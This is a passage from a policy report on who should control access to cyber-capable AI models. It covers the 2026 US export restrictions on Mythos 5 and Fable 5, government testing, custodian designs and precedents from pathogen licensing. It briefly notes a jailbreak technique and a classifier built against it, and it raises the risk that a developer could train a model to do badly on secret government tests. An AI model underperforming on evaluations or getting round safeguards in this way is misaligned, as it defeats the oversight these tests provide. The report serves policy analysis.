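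The government lifted the licence requirement in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5, which let a set of US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure use the model again. On 30 June he wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either Mythos 5 or Fable 5 (Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026), and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. The restriction had lasted 18 days. Foreign Glasswing partners waited longer for Mythos 5 because Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over their access after the legal requirement ended.

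Anthropic made several concessions. It trained a classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests. It promised the government early access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside official testers, and a large allocation of computing power. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Officials and developers had no agreed way to distinguish minor jailbreaks from emergencies.

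### Executive Order 14409

Ten days before Lutnick's letter, President Trump had chosen a voluntary approach. He had postponed signing an earlier, broader draft in May, reportedly after technology executives objected, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). The signed text appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Apart from a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, these are the provisions that matter for access and testing:

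| Provision | What it provides | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| 2(c)(iii) | Help in getting security tools, including powerful models "where appropriate", for public agencies and operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities | The Department of Homeland Security, through its cyber agency CISA |
| 3(a) | Classified tests of cyber ability, and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model" | Several agencies design the tests; the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes the determination |
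| 3(b)(i) | A way to find out whether a model in development meets the threshold | Developers, if they wish |
| 3(b)(ii) | Government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model, with protection for trade secrets | Developers, if they wish |
| 3(b)(iii) | Joint selection of the trusted partners who get early access | Developers, if they wish, with the government |
| 3(c) | No authority under section 3 for compulsory licences or approval before release | – |
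| 4 | Priority for prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers | The Attorney General |
| 5 | No change to agencies' existing legal powers, and no new rights that anyone can enforce in court | – |

The 30 days come before release to partners, so officials would see a model before even a group like Glasswing did. A developer that declines to take part can still have its model labelled. Breaking Defense (2026) points out that the NSA may assess a model without telling its developer the result. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) stresses that the final decision lies with an intelligence agency, not a civilian body.

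Lutnick demanded a licence ten days after section 3(c) appeared to promise that nobody would need one. His demand is formally compatible with the order because 3(c) limits only section 3, and section 5 leaves export law unchanged. In a Transformer column, *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, a supporter of AI oversight complained that the administration had reached for "the fastest and least answerable instrument it had". Kessler has since warned in Congress that his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model whose developer stays outside the order's process, so a company may reasonably doubt that the process is voluntary.

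Officials finished the voluntary framework by its deadline of 1 August. But Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Stan (2026) found in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large companies had read it but most open-source developers had not. There is a case for keeping the tests secret, since a developer could train a model to do badly on them, but that does not explain why the government keeps secret how it picks trusted partners. An applicant can learn more about selection from Anthropic's published rules for penetration testers than from the government.

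In October, the US administration's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December, officials and six companies that had signed a voluntary White House accord set dates for carrying it out, including 31 December for hiring an outside auditor.

### Britain loses and regains early access

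Britain has no major AI developer of its own, and AISI has no legal power to make foreign ones cooperate. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes AISI as relying on the companies' goodwill. In September, goodwill was not enough, because the companies also had to consider the US government's wishes.

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting AISI test it beforehand. This was the first time it had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations. AISI's director told a parliamentary committee chair that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the US had access. Three weeks later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites a Politico report that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked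 both companies not to share new models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official said this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". But AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release earlier that month, so the policy was either new in practice or allowed sharing once the Americans had finished testing.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its request, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). The Telegraph also reported that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for the change. The next day Narayan confirmed that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers had never confirmed a general loss of access. When Bloomberg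 asked Narayan how long the change would last, he replied that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

Access has continued since. The Zero Energy results of 1 December covered GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards disabled, which AISI could hardly have arranged without OpenAI's help. The British government had also announced another £120 million for AISI on 24 October, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. But Britain gained no enforceable right to early access and could lose it if the US government changed its position again.

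### The case for state control

Unlike a company choosing between a hospital and a power grid, a government answers to voters and courts. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that two days before Lutnick's letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party". He also wanted protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The June order came from an elected administration but offered little of that protection, and Rozenshtein concluded that Congress would have to set the standards and procedure.

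Governments also know things that developers don't, such as which networks a foreign intelligence service has already entered. Representative Josh Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace official reviews. Capacity is a problem for the US government too. CAISI, since renamed CAISSI, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that CAISSI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials also said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The NSA is far better equipped, but it also does offensive work.

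The best argument for government control is that a law can bind every developer. Anthropic can restrict only its own models, and it expected rivals to catch up within a year. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Dilyn Loveless argues that export controls have long covered intangible technology and exist precisely for dual-use capabilities. Gottheimer and a Republican colleague, Mike Lawler, proposed a more orderly process on 10 November. Their bill, described in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, would require developers to show covered models to the NSA before release. The agency would have 30 days to review them, with a possible 30-day extension, and release would generally depend on following its recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. This rule addresses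 the worry that a slow government review would use up the defenders' head start, provided the agency does not routinely ask for the extension.

### Governments that also attack

Ball objects to government control because of governments' incentives. Software companies want to find and fix the flaws in their products. Governments want that too, but they also keep some flaws secret to use for espionage or attack. Ball argues that this makes them the only fully legitimate actors with a reason to want the world's software to be less secure. For example, Microsoft might use Mythos to find and repair a flaw that American spies have been exploiting for years. An agency that controlled access to the model could protect its stock of flaws by keeping the model from Microsoft. Ball expects that a regulator with sole power over releases would hoard models and that politicians of either party would interfere.

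There are good replies to Ball's theory about hoarding. Under the US Vulnerabilities Equities Process, several agencies already decide together whether to disclose a flaw. Ball himself mentions this process and says that China, Russia and Iran have no known equivalent. American agencies also run the same commercial software as everyone else, so unrepaired flaws endanger them too. The June case doesn't look much like hoarding either, since the first outside users whom Lutnick readmitted to Mythos 5 were defenders of critical infrastructure. The White House's earlier refusal to widen access to Mythos Preview fits Ball's theory better, but fear of theft or misuse would explain it equally well.

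Ball's argument is strongest against the arrangement the US has chosen. The NSA spies on foreign networks, and its director uses secret tests to decide which models count as dangerous. An outsider could not tell a cautious decision from a self-serving one. Moving the decision to a civilian agency would help, although the White House could still pressure that agency. Ball would keep the state involved. He proposes public thresholds that never fall below what the best freely downloadable model can do, with licensed private bodies checking the developers' claims.

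The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues more broadly that restrictions concentrate power in a few companies and US agencies while drawing money and attention away from repairing weak systems. It cites an estimate that open models trail the leaders by only six to nine months, so restrictions soon stop working. But that delay is useful if defenders use it to patch systems, and the paper concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos. It also criticises a proposed $700 million cut to CISA. The cut would be a bad way to prepare for AI-assisted attacks, but controlling access did not make it necessary. Removing the government's powers would also leave the companies' powers in place.

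The worry about political leverage is better supported. The government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable abilities, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as vindicating the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. However, the warning came from an Anthropic investor, the controls ended once a new classifier was in place, and on 26 June another developer also limited a launch to a small group at the government's request. The motive remains uncertain, and the government could have reduced suspicion by publishing a standard and applying it to everyone.

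Allies have a simpler complaint, which is that foreign customers lost two models overnight in June because of a dispute they had no part in. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, argues that the shutdown hurt the people defending networks, and Lawfare describes a lasting loss of trust. The Japanese developer Sakana advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", and even the American defence contractor Palantir advised customers abroad to use open models they could control themselves. The American government can answer that its first duty is to protect Americans, and that countries often limit the sharing of sensitive technology. That argument justifies withholding a model from foreign users better than it justifies withholding it from AISI, whose tests could have warned Americans about the same risks.

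## Independent custodians and how they would work

Anthropic sells security products in competition with companies whose access it controls, and the NSA spies on foreign networks while deciding which models count as dangerous. The main appeal of an independent custodian is that it should have neither conflict of interest. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have founded one that holds or runs a cyber-capable model for others. The written proposals are mostly short, and several describe arrangements that fall short of custody.

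### The proposals as written

The best-known proposal is one sentence in Anthropic's announcement of Project Glasswing. Anthropic suggested that an independent body bringing together private and public organisations "might be the ideal home for continued work on these large-scale cybersecurity projects", meaning the scanning and repair of important software. It did not offer to give the body Mythos Preview's weights or let it choose the model's users. In June, Anthropic said it was talking to third parties about reviewing and patching many more open-source flaws, which fits the idea of a body that would help repair software but not control the model. In October, it moved the existing Glasswing members into Specialized Access, the top tier of its own verification programme, so for now Anthropic still controls access.

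Zhuo and colleagues give more detail on how a hacking model would be used. They would test each version of the model and assign it to a tier that determines where it may run. The model would attack faithful copies of real systems, cut off from the public internet, and a tamper-evident log would record every tool it used. Only defensive products would leave this environment, such as suggested patches, tests that show whether a flaw has come back, and separate models trained to detect and repair flaws. They assign this work to "organizations", a term that could cover developers as well as custodians.

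*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) proposes a government-hosted version. It argues that the US should regulate AI systems by what they can demonstrably do instead of by how much computing power went into them. Developers would place their models in "NAIRR Secure", an air-gapped facility (one with no connection to outside networks) within the National AI Research Resource, a US programme that supplies researchers with computing power. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, would design the tests, so the people running the machines would not judge the models. The facility would have custody of the models only for evaluation, so a hospital could not bring its software there for repair. Gupta and Reddie concede that central testing can become a bottleneck that favours whoever has privileged access. A facility that also served defenders would have a much longer queue.

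*Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024), a Hoover Institution essay, proposes a go-between that would work inside and outside the leading AI companies while protecting their trade secrets. The go-between would assess the worst threats and guide work on countermeasures, which might mean combining the companies' models with classified data. It would be a government institution, so it would not be independent of the state.

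Someone who objects to companies choosing the users could also ask for measures short of custody, which would leave the weights on the developer's computers. An outside body could set the criteria for access, and a regulator answerable to elected politicians could enforce them. The law could stop any single developer from deciding alone, and it could give AISI the right to test the strongest models and refer them to a regulator able to delay their release.

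Most of the other plans from 2026 are for oversight bodies. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *After Mythos* argues that Glasswing is not a governance scheme and calls for independent checks before release. In July, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded standards body to do such testing. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed his proposal or welcomed it as a starting point.

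The closest thing to a working custodian is Akrites, which handles software flaws rather than AI models. The Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts many open-source projects, announced it in June together with about 20 other organisations, including Anthropic and OpenAI. Its shared response team is meant to take in reports of flaws in open-source software, agree fixes with the maintainers, and step in where a critical program no longer has maintainers. By August its technical chief had received thousands of reports, of which he thought 30% were duplicates. He told Poireault (2026), in *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September*, that the platform would start taking automated reports the following month. In July the US government began its own clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, which Poireault (2026), in *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*, describes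 as a programme to speed up the detection and repair of flaws. Neither Akrites nor Gold Eagle has announced plans to hold a restricted model for others.

### Four designs

The word "custodian" can cover four arrangements that require very different things of a developer. Under full custody, the custodian alone holds the weights and runs the model. With a licensed copy, the custodian runs the model for approved users while the developer keeps the original. An outside gatekeeper only decides who may use the model, and the developer runs it. A repair service runs the model on software that people send in and returns reports and fixes, but doesn't give them access to the model.

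| Design | What the developer hands over | Who pays for computing | Who can stop a job | What fails first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full custody | The weights, the software that runs them and the safeguards, with no copy kept | The custodian | The custodian | The developer's consent |
| Licensed copy | A copy of the same things, under contract | The custodian, which may charge users | The custodian; the developer only if the contract gives it a way | The supply of new versions |
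| Outside gatekeeper | The decision on who gets access, and records of what users do | The developer, which charges users as it does now | The developer directly; the gatekeeper by withdrawing approval | Enforcement against the developer |
| Repair service | A copy of the weights, or hosted access with reduced safeguards | The custodian, from fees or grants | The custodian; also the developer, if it hosts the model | Human checking of the results |

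Full custody is difficult because the dangerous model and the ordinary product can be the same model, as with Claude Mythos 5 and the public Claude Fable 5. If Anthropic gave up the weights of Mythos 5, it would lose Fable 5 as well. If it kept a copy so it could keep selling Fable 5, the custodian would not have exclusive control, and the weights could be stolen from either place. The custodian could solve this by running the public product too, but then it would have to serve all of Anthropic's customers for that model, which would make it an AI company.

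A licensed copy avoids that problem, but it creates a second set of weights. The contract would have to specify whether the custodian may loosen the classifiers or retrain the model, and what happens to the files when the licence ends. The developer would probably want a right to inspect, since it can't tell from outside whether the custodian has deleted the files. The custodian's main worry would be falling behind. Mythos Preview improved markedly within a month, so a custodian that got one update a year would spend most of the year running an inferior model.

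An outside gatekeeper would be the cheapest of the four and could start soonest. Anthropic already reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government, so it can evidently run a model for customers it did not choose alone. However, the developer would still decide which models and features count as restricted. If the gatekeeper turned a company down, the developer could offer that company much the same capability through a product outside the restricted programme, as Anthropic does with Claude Security. The gatekeeper would also see only the records that the developer keeps. Some of Anthropic's customers are exempt from data retention, so a gatekeeper would have to either end those exemptions or approve people whose work it could not check.

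A repair service resembles Claude Security, except that the custodian would have no competing product to favour. This design gives users the least power of the four, and some legitimate users would find it useless. A penetration tester, for example, has to direct the attack and adjust it as it develops, and can't do that by sending in code and waiting for a report.

### One request, handled two ways

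Suppose a company with 40 employees and no security specialist makes the software that small water utilities use to open valves and control the dose of chlorine. The company asks a custodian to examine its code.

If the custodian has a licensed copy, it first checks that the company is real and owns the code. It also checks that its own licence covers industrial control systems, which the developer may have excluded. It then sets up an isolated computer with the company's program and a simulated valve controller, and gives one of the company's engineers a login. She asks the model to look for flaws, and it reports that the program carries out the first command in a remote message before checking the password. She isn't sure how serious this is, so she asks for an exploit. The custodian's classifiers allow the request because the target is the simulated controller, and the exploit opens the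 simulated valve.

The engineer now knows the flaw is urgent, and she can ask follow-up questions until she understands it. She also has working code that would open valves at every utility using the program. The custodian can forbid her to download it, but she could write down how it works. Her company still has to write the patch, test it and persuade the utilities to install it. If the company decides this is too expensive, the custodian will know about a dangerous flaw that nobody is fixing.

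With a repair service, the engineer never gets a login. The company sends its code, instructions for building the program, its existing tests and a description of what the equipment must do. The custodian makes the same check on ownership, because otherwise a criminal could send in stolen code and get back a list of ways to attack it. The custodian's staff run the model in a sealed environment like the one Zhuo and colleagues describe. The model finds the same flaw, builds the same exploit to confirm it, and writes a patch that checks the password first. A second copy of the model tries to break the patch and fails.

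A person still has to decide whether the patch is right. Suppose the company had let the first command through on purpose, so that an emergency shut-off would work even when the password server was down. The patch would remove this safety feature and still pass every test, because nobody had written a test for that situation. Team Atlanta, a group of university and Samsung researchers, found errors of this general kind when it tested AI-written patches on 63 real crashes. The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, reports that the best set-ups fixed about 71% correctly. But even with the best set-up, about 20% of the patches passed all the automated checks and were still wrong. The custodian's reviewer probably wouldn't know why the shut-off works as it does, so she would have to call the engineer.

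At the end, the company gets a patch that keeps the shut-off working, which it might not have been able to write itself, along with a description of the flaw and a new test. The custodian keeps the exploit. A skilled attacker could rebuild it from the description, so withholding the exploit gives limited protection. A larger benefit is that nobody outside the custodian's staff can use the model to attack somebody else's software halfway through a session.

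If the faulty code came from an open-source library that other manufacturers also use, the custodian would need to tell the library's maintainers before the water company's patch revealed the flaw. Under Akrites's rules for such cases, every report starts at the highest level of confidentiality and only the assigned team can read it, according to The Decoder's *Linux Foundation and 20 tech giants launch Akrites to fix open-source flaws*.

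### The plan for an atomic authority

The closest precedent for full custody is an American plan from 1946. That January, Secretary of State James Byrnes asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to work out how to control atomic energy internationally. The committee appointed a panel of consultants under David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large public power company. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer supplied many of the panel's ideas. The State Department published the plan in March as *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, usually known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

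The consultants faced a dual-use problem, because a country that mines uranium, enriches it and builds reactors for peaceful purposes has done much of the work needed for a bomb. They rejected a weapons ban enforced only by inspectors, who would have to guess what a government meant to do with plants that could serve either purpose. They also expected national rivalry to continue as long as nations ran such plants themselves.

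They proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would take over the dangerous activities from individual countries. It would control the world's uranium and thorium, own and operate the plants that could make material for bombs, and do the research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could still do work that the consultants considered safe, such as using radioactive tracers in medicine or running small research reactors, under licence from the Authority. Inspection would become much easier, because any enrichment plant outside the Authority would break the rules regardless of its owner's intentions. The Authority would spread its plants across many countries. A government that seized the ones on its territory would alert all the others, which would also have plants on their territory.

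The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would hand over its knowledge and plants in stages. The consultants left the timetable to later negotiations.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the proposal to the United Nations. Baruch thought it needed penalties, so the version he presented on 14 June 1946 kept an international authority but added swift punishment for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the system of control was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out the controls. He also refused to give up the veto. On 30 December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes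 to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

The order of the steps was probably a bigger obstacle than the veto, which got much of the attention. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its mines and factories to foreigners while the Americans still had bombs, and Gromyko's would have required the Americans to disarm before they knew whether the controls worked. Stalin had also already ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, so he probably would not have accepted even the original version without Baruch's additions.

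A custodian for AI models would have to settle the same question of who gives up what first. If Anthropic handed over its best model and OpenAI did not, Anthropic would lose customers without making the world much safer. AI models are also harder to control physically than nuclear materials were in 1946. Uranium ore is hard to get and enrichment plants are hard to hide, whereas anyone with access to model weights can copy them onto disks. But unlike the Atomic Development Authority, a modest custodian can start with contracts with two or three companies in one country, without needing hostile superpowers to agree.

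### Possible hosts

The Linux Foundation already works with the main American developers. It runs Akrites with them, and in December 2025 it took charge of three AI projects: Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, OpenAI's AGENTS.md and Block's goose (Linux Foundation, 2025). Competing companies clearly trust it to look after things they share. But Anthropic had good reason to give away the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to other software, because it becomes more valuable to Anthropic as more people use it. Developers have less reason to hand over a restricted model, which is valuable partly because others don't have it.

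The foundation's independence is also open to question. AWS, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI jointly put $12.5 million into its security work. Akrites members pay fees and each lend one to ten engineers. If a custodian were staffed this way, an employee of a larger competitor might review a small security firm's application. The foundation could reduce this problem by hiring its own reviewers and keeping the lent engineers on repairs.

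A second possibility is a federally funded research and development centre, an institute that a university, non-profit or company runs for a US government agency under a long-term agreement. Federal rules give these centres unusual access to confidential data from government and industry, and restrict them from competing with private firms. One such centre is Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, whose CERT Coordination Center has handled reports of flaws from many companies for decades. In 2020 the CERT Coordination Center built the system on which Akrites is basing its platform. Oak Ridge and Lawrence Livermore national laboratories are also such centres, and Zelikow and colleagues noted in 2024 that the government planned to build up secure computing at both.

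The Software Engineering Institute has the necessary competence, but the Defense Department sponsors it. Dean Ball worries that governments prefer to keep some flaws secret, and that worry applies to any laboratory that depends on a military sponsor. He also points out that contractors sell hacking services to governments, so putting a contractor between the state and the model does not by itself remove the conflict. The agreement with the sponsor would need to require the centre to report every flaw to the software's maker and refuse any order to withhold one. Foreign customers might reasonably doubt that such a clause would survive a crisis.

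An international body would answer their complaint better. In October, around 400 scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for one that would set standards for containing cyber-capable models and keep a register of serious security incidents, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. They did not ask for it to have custody of the models. Their letter neither founded the body nor gave it legal power over any company, according to Arab48's *علماء يقترحون رقابة دولية لتوثيق إخفاقات خروج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة* (2026). Arab48 also reports that Canada's AI minister had discussed with other G7 ministers a council that would assess models, which is also oversight rather than custody.

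An international body that wanted to hold weights would need American permission to receive them. Sending the files to Geneva would be a much clearer export than letting someone in Canada query the model. A US framework of January 2025 would have controlled the export of some trained weights, although the government soon announced that it would rescind the framework. Even if the body were based in the United States, another order like Lutnick's in June would lock out its foreign staff. Its members would also have to agree on which countries' defenders to serve, and what to do if an allied government stopped being a democracy.

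A federally funded centre that runs a repair service looks like the most practical first attempt. It could use the model inside a secure facility and report the flaws it finds in open-source code to Akrites. An international body could still set standards and register incidents, since neither task requires it to possess anything dangerous.

### Cost and skilled staff

A repair service could afford the computing. According to Anthropic figures relayed by the Internet Governance Project, a thousand runs over the OpenBSD operating system's code cost less than $20,000, and several hundred over FFmpeg's cost about $10,000. At those prices, examining a thousand projects of similar size would cost roughly $10 million to $20 million, which is one to two times CAISI's annual budget but only a tenth to a fifth of the $100 million in credits that Anthropic committed to Glasswing. A custodian that held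 its own weights would also have to buy or rent chips and protect them against foreign intelligence services, which could cost far more than the scans.

A custodian will find it harder to recruit people than to raise money. In its first progress report on Glasswing, Anthropic said that it and its partners had found more than ten thousand flaws rated high or critical, and that progress now depended on how fast people could verify, disclose and patch them. A custodian that only ran more scans would therefore add to the backlog. Custodians would also compete with developers, security firms and intelligence agencies for the same small group of specialists. Team Atlanta's researchers reviewed all 630 patches in their study by hand, which limited the study's size more than computing costs did.

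Lilienthal's consultants considered a similar difficulty, doubting that able scientists would spend their careers policing other people's work. They proposed that the Atomic Development Authority run plants and do research partly to attract good people. The same reasoning favours a custodian that finds and repairs flaws over one that only reads applications. Engineers on loan could help it start. If about 20 Akrites members each lent one to ten, it would have 20 to 200 people. The shortage may also ease, since the share of flaws that AI systems patched correctly rose from about 52% to 71% in a year.

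The Internet Governance Project expects restricted clubs like Glasswing to become untenable once many people have comparable models, unless the clubs offer something their members can't easily get elsewhere. If it is right, that is another reason to invest in checking, because an organization that only controlled access to a model would have little left to do, while a repair service would still have its reviewers and its relationships with software makers, and could switch to whatever model was best.

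### Why a developer would cooperate

A custodian needs each new model soon after it appears, and the developer has no obvious reason to supply it. A competitor could learn trade secrets from a badly protected copy. The developer would also lose revenue and the close contact with security customers that helps it improve the next version. The political benefit is uncertain too, because handing Mythos 5 to an American custodian would not have protected it from Lutnick's letter.

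A law could require all developers to supply their models, so that none would have to go first. Without a law, a custodian has to offer developers something in return. It could take over the expensive checking for which Anthropic has been seeking outside help. It could also make decisions that would cause a developer trouble either way, such as which of two competing security firms gets access. Neither benefit seems large enough to persuade a company to give up its weights, but they might be enough to persuade it to provide hosted access, which it can withdraw.

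Depending on a single developer would still be risky, so a custodian should have contracts with at least two. It could also run an open-weight model on its own machines as a reserve. That model would be weaker, but nobody could revoke the custodian's access to it.

Some defenders would go further and rely on open models from the start. In July, 27 organisations including NVIDIA, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation formed the Open Secure AI Alliance to promote this approach, citing the break-in at Hugging Face. Help Net Security's *Tech giants form alliance to put open AI in cyber defenders' hands* (2026) quotes NVIDIA's account that closed AI tools could not tell attackers from defenders and blocked the investigation. Hugging Face instead ran the open-weight model GLM 5.2 on its own computers to analyse more than 17,000 actions by the intruder. NVIDIA has an interest in this conclusion because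 it sells the chips people need to run their own models. The example is still difficult for custodians, because a company under attack can't wait two days for a decision or send its confidential logs to a repair service and hope for a quick reply. A custodian would need an emergency procedure, ideally with approval in advance, and even then some companies would sensibly keep an open model ready. A custodian could still do the slower work of examining and repairing software.

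Parts of a repair service already exist. The Linux Foundation got hosted access to Mythos Preview as a Glasswing launch partner, and it has been assembling a team to handle flaws through Akrites. It could offer to examine software for outsiders, such as the hypothetical water company, without any developer giving up its weights. Anthropic would have to approve the service, because its verification programme requires separate permission for work done for clients. Anthropic would also have to promise some notice before withdrawing access. Under the programme's current terms, it can withdraw access at its sole discretion, which could leave the water company with a confirmed flaw and a half-tested patch.

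## Pathogens and explosives: licensing the possession of dangerous materials

A security firm that loses Anthropic's approval cannot appeal to anyone outside the company. In the United States, a laboratory that wants to keep anthrax bacteria deals with government agencies under published rules on who may handle the bacteria, how to lock them up and what to do if a vial goes missing. Quarries that use explosives follow similar rules. In both cases the same material is useful and dangerous, since researchers need live pathogens to test vaccines and a charge that breaks rock can also bring down a building. A custodian for AI could borrow much from these schemes, but some of their best controls work only because the material is physical.

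### The Select Agent Program, step by step

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with ties to white-supremacist groups, ordered plague bacteria by post from a commercial supplier. Owning them was legal, so prosecutors had to charge him with fraud over how he ordered them. Congress regulated transfers of dangerous pathogens the next year. After letters containing anthrax killed five people in 2001, Congress extended the rules to possession. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Agriculture Department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service run the resulting Federal Select Agent Program.

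The programme is based on a list of pathogens and toxins, including the organisms that cause anthrax, plague and Ebola. Officials weigh how badly each one would harm people, how easily it spreads and whether treatments or vaccines exist, and they must review the list every two years. In 2010, Executive Order 13546 required agencies to match security to the risk while disturbing legitimate work as little as possible. In response, they created Tier 1 for the agents whose misuse poses the greatest risk. The rules cover toxins only above a set amount, so a laboratory can keep a small quantity for research without registering.

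An institution that wants to hold a listed agent has to register first. It tells the government which agents it wants, which rooms it will use, who will work there and what experiments they plan. It also names a responsible official with authority to enforce the rules on site. Registration lasts up to three years and covers only what the application described, so a laboratory that wants another agent or another room has to amend its registration. A hospital that finds a listed agent in a patient's sample doesn't need to register, but it must report the finding and transfer or destroy the sample within seven days.

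The FBI checks everyone who will have access, using fingerprints and government databases. The law bars several groups, including people with serious criminal convictions, users of illegal drugs and most nationals of countries that the US designates as sponsors of terrorism. Because this check can reveal past conduct but not intentions, the institution must also judge the suitability of each person who will have access to Tier 1 agents, and keep doing so after they start work.

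The institution then writes a security plan for its own site. It must lock up the agents, record who enters, and keep an inventory of those in long-term storage. A Tier 1 agent needs at least three barriers between it and the public. Guards or police must be able to arrive within 15 minutes of an alarm, unless the barriers would hold an intruder for longer. The government must approve each shipment of a sample to another registered laboratory.

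Inspectors visit a laboratory before it first registers and then usually at least once every three years. The Federal Select Agent Program aims to send the laboratory a final inspection report within 30 business days. A laboratory that discovers a theft, loss or release must tell the programme immediately and file a written report within seven days. The law requires the two departments to tell Congress the number and nature of these reports every year, according to the programme's *Report to Congress* (2021). Anyone who keeps a listed agent without registering can go to prison for up to five years.

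The Federal Select Agent Program reported 230 registered institutions in 2024, of which 36% were universities and 17% were companies. Active clearances were held by 8,902 people, and 18 people were refused access. Inspectors made 196 visits. Laboratories reported no thefts and nine losses. One of the nine was later found, and the programme traced the other eight to record-keeping errors. Laboratories also made 273 reports of releases, a category that covers accidents inside the laboratory as well as escapes from it, but none led to illness or spread outside. The programme suspended or revoked no registrations and referred 14 security matters to the FBI.

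These are good results, although they depend heavily on laboratories reporting their own mistakes. The 273 release reports suggest that many do. The inventory looks less useful for detecting theft, because eight of its nine warnings in 2024 were about paperwork. It also has a gap that matters for comparisons with software, because bacteria grow. A staff member could take a trace from a vial and culture it elsewhere without changing the number of vials. The FBI concluded that the 2001 anthrax letters came from Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist who worked with anthrax and was authorized to enter the room where he kept it. If the FBI was right, no inventory would have stopped him, but he died before any trial, and a National Research Council panel later found that the genetic evidence alone could not settle the matter.

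### Smallpox and its two repositories

The arrangement for storing variola, the virus that causes smallpox, is the nearest thing to a working global custodian. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared the disease eradicated in 1980, less than two years after a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, died of an infection traced to a laboratory. Laboratories around the world destroyed their stocks or sent them to authorised repositories. Two of these remain, one at the CDC in Atlanta and the other at VECTOR, a state research centre near Novosibirsk in Russia. According to WHO (2022), VECTOR held 120 strains in 2021, and the CDC held 360 isolates, or samples from separate cases.

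A WHO expert committee, described in WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*, oversees all research with the live virus, the inspections of both sites and the distribution of variola DNA to other researchers. WHO neither owns the virus nor guards the buildings. The committee votes every year on each project. *Report on work with live variola virus*, a presentation by Hutson, the head of the CDC's poxvirus branch, explains what applicants have to show. They need convincing results from related, less dangerous viruses, and a reason why those viruses are no longer enough, such as a request from the US drug regulator for data on smallpox itself. The CDC had eight approved projects at the time: three on treatments, two on vaccines, two on diagnostic tests and one on infecting mice. WHO does not permit researchers to put variola genes into related viruses, which might make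 those viruses more harmful.

The committee also sees how much the laboratories use the virus. In 2021 the CDC reported using it 28 times, 25 of them to develop antibody treatments. It also reported that a freezer serving as one of its two long-term repositories broke down in April 2021. Staff moved the samples to another freezer and returned them on 2 August. The CDC told WHO about the move in writing. A developer that hosts a restricted model could report to an outside body in the same way whenever it moves the weights.

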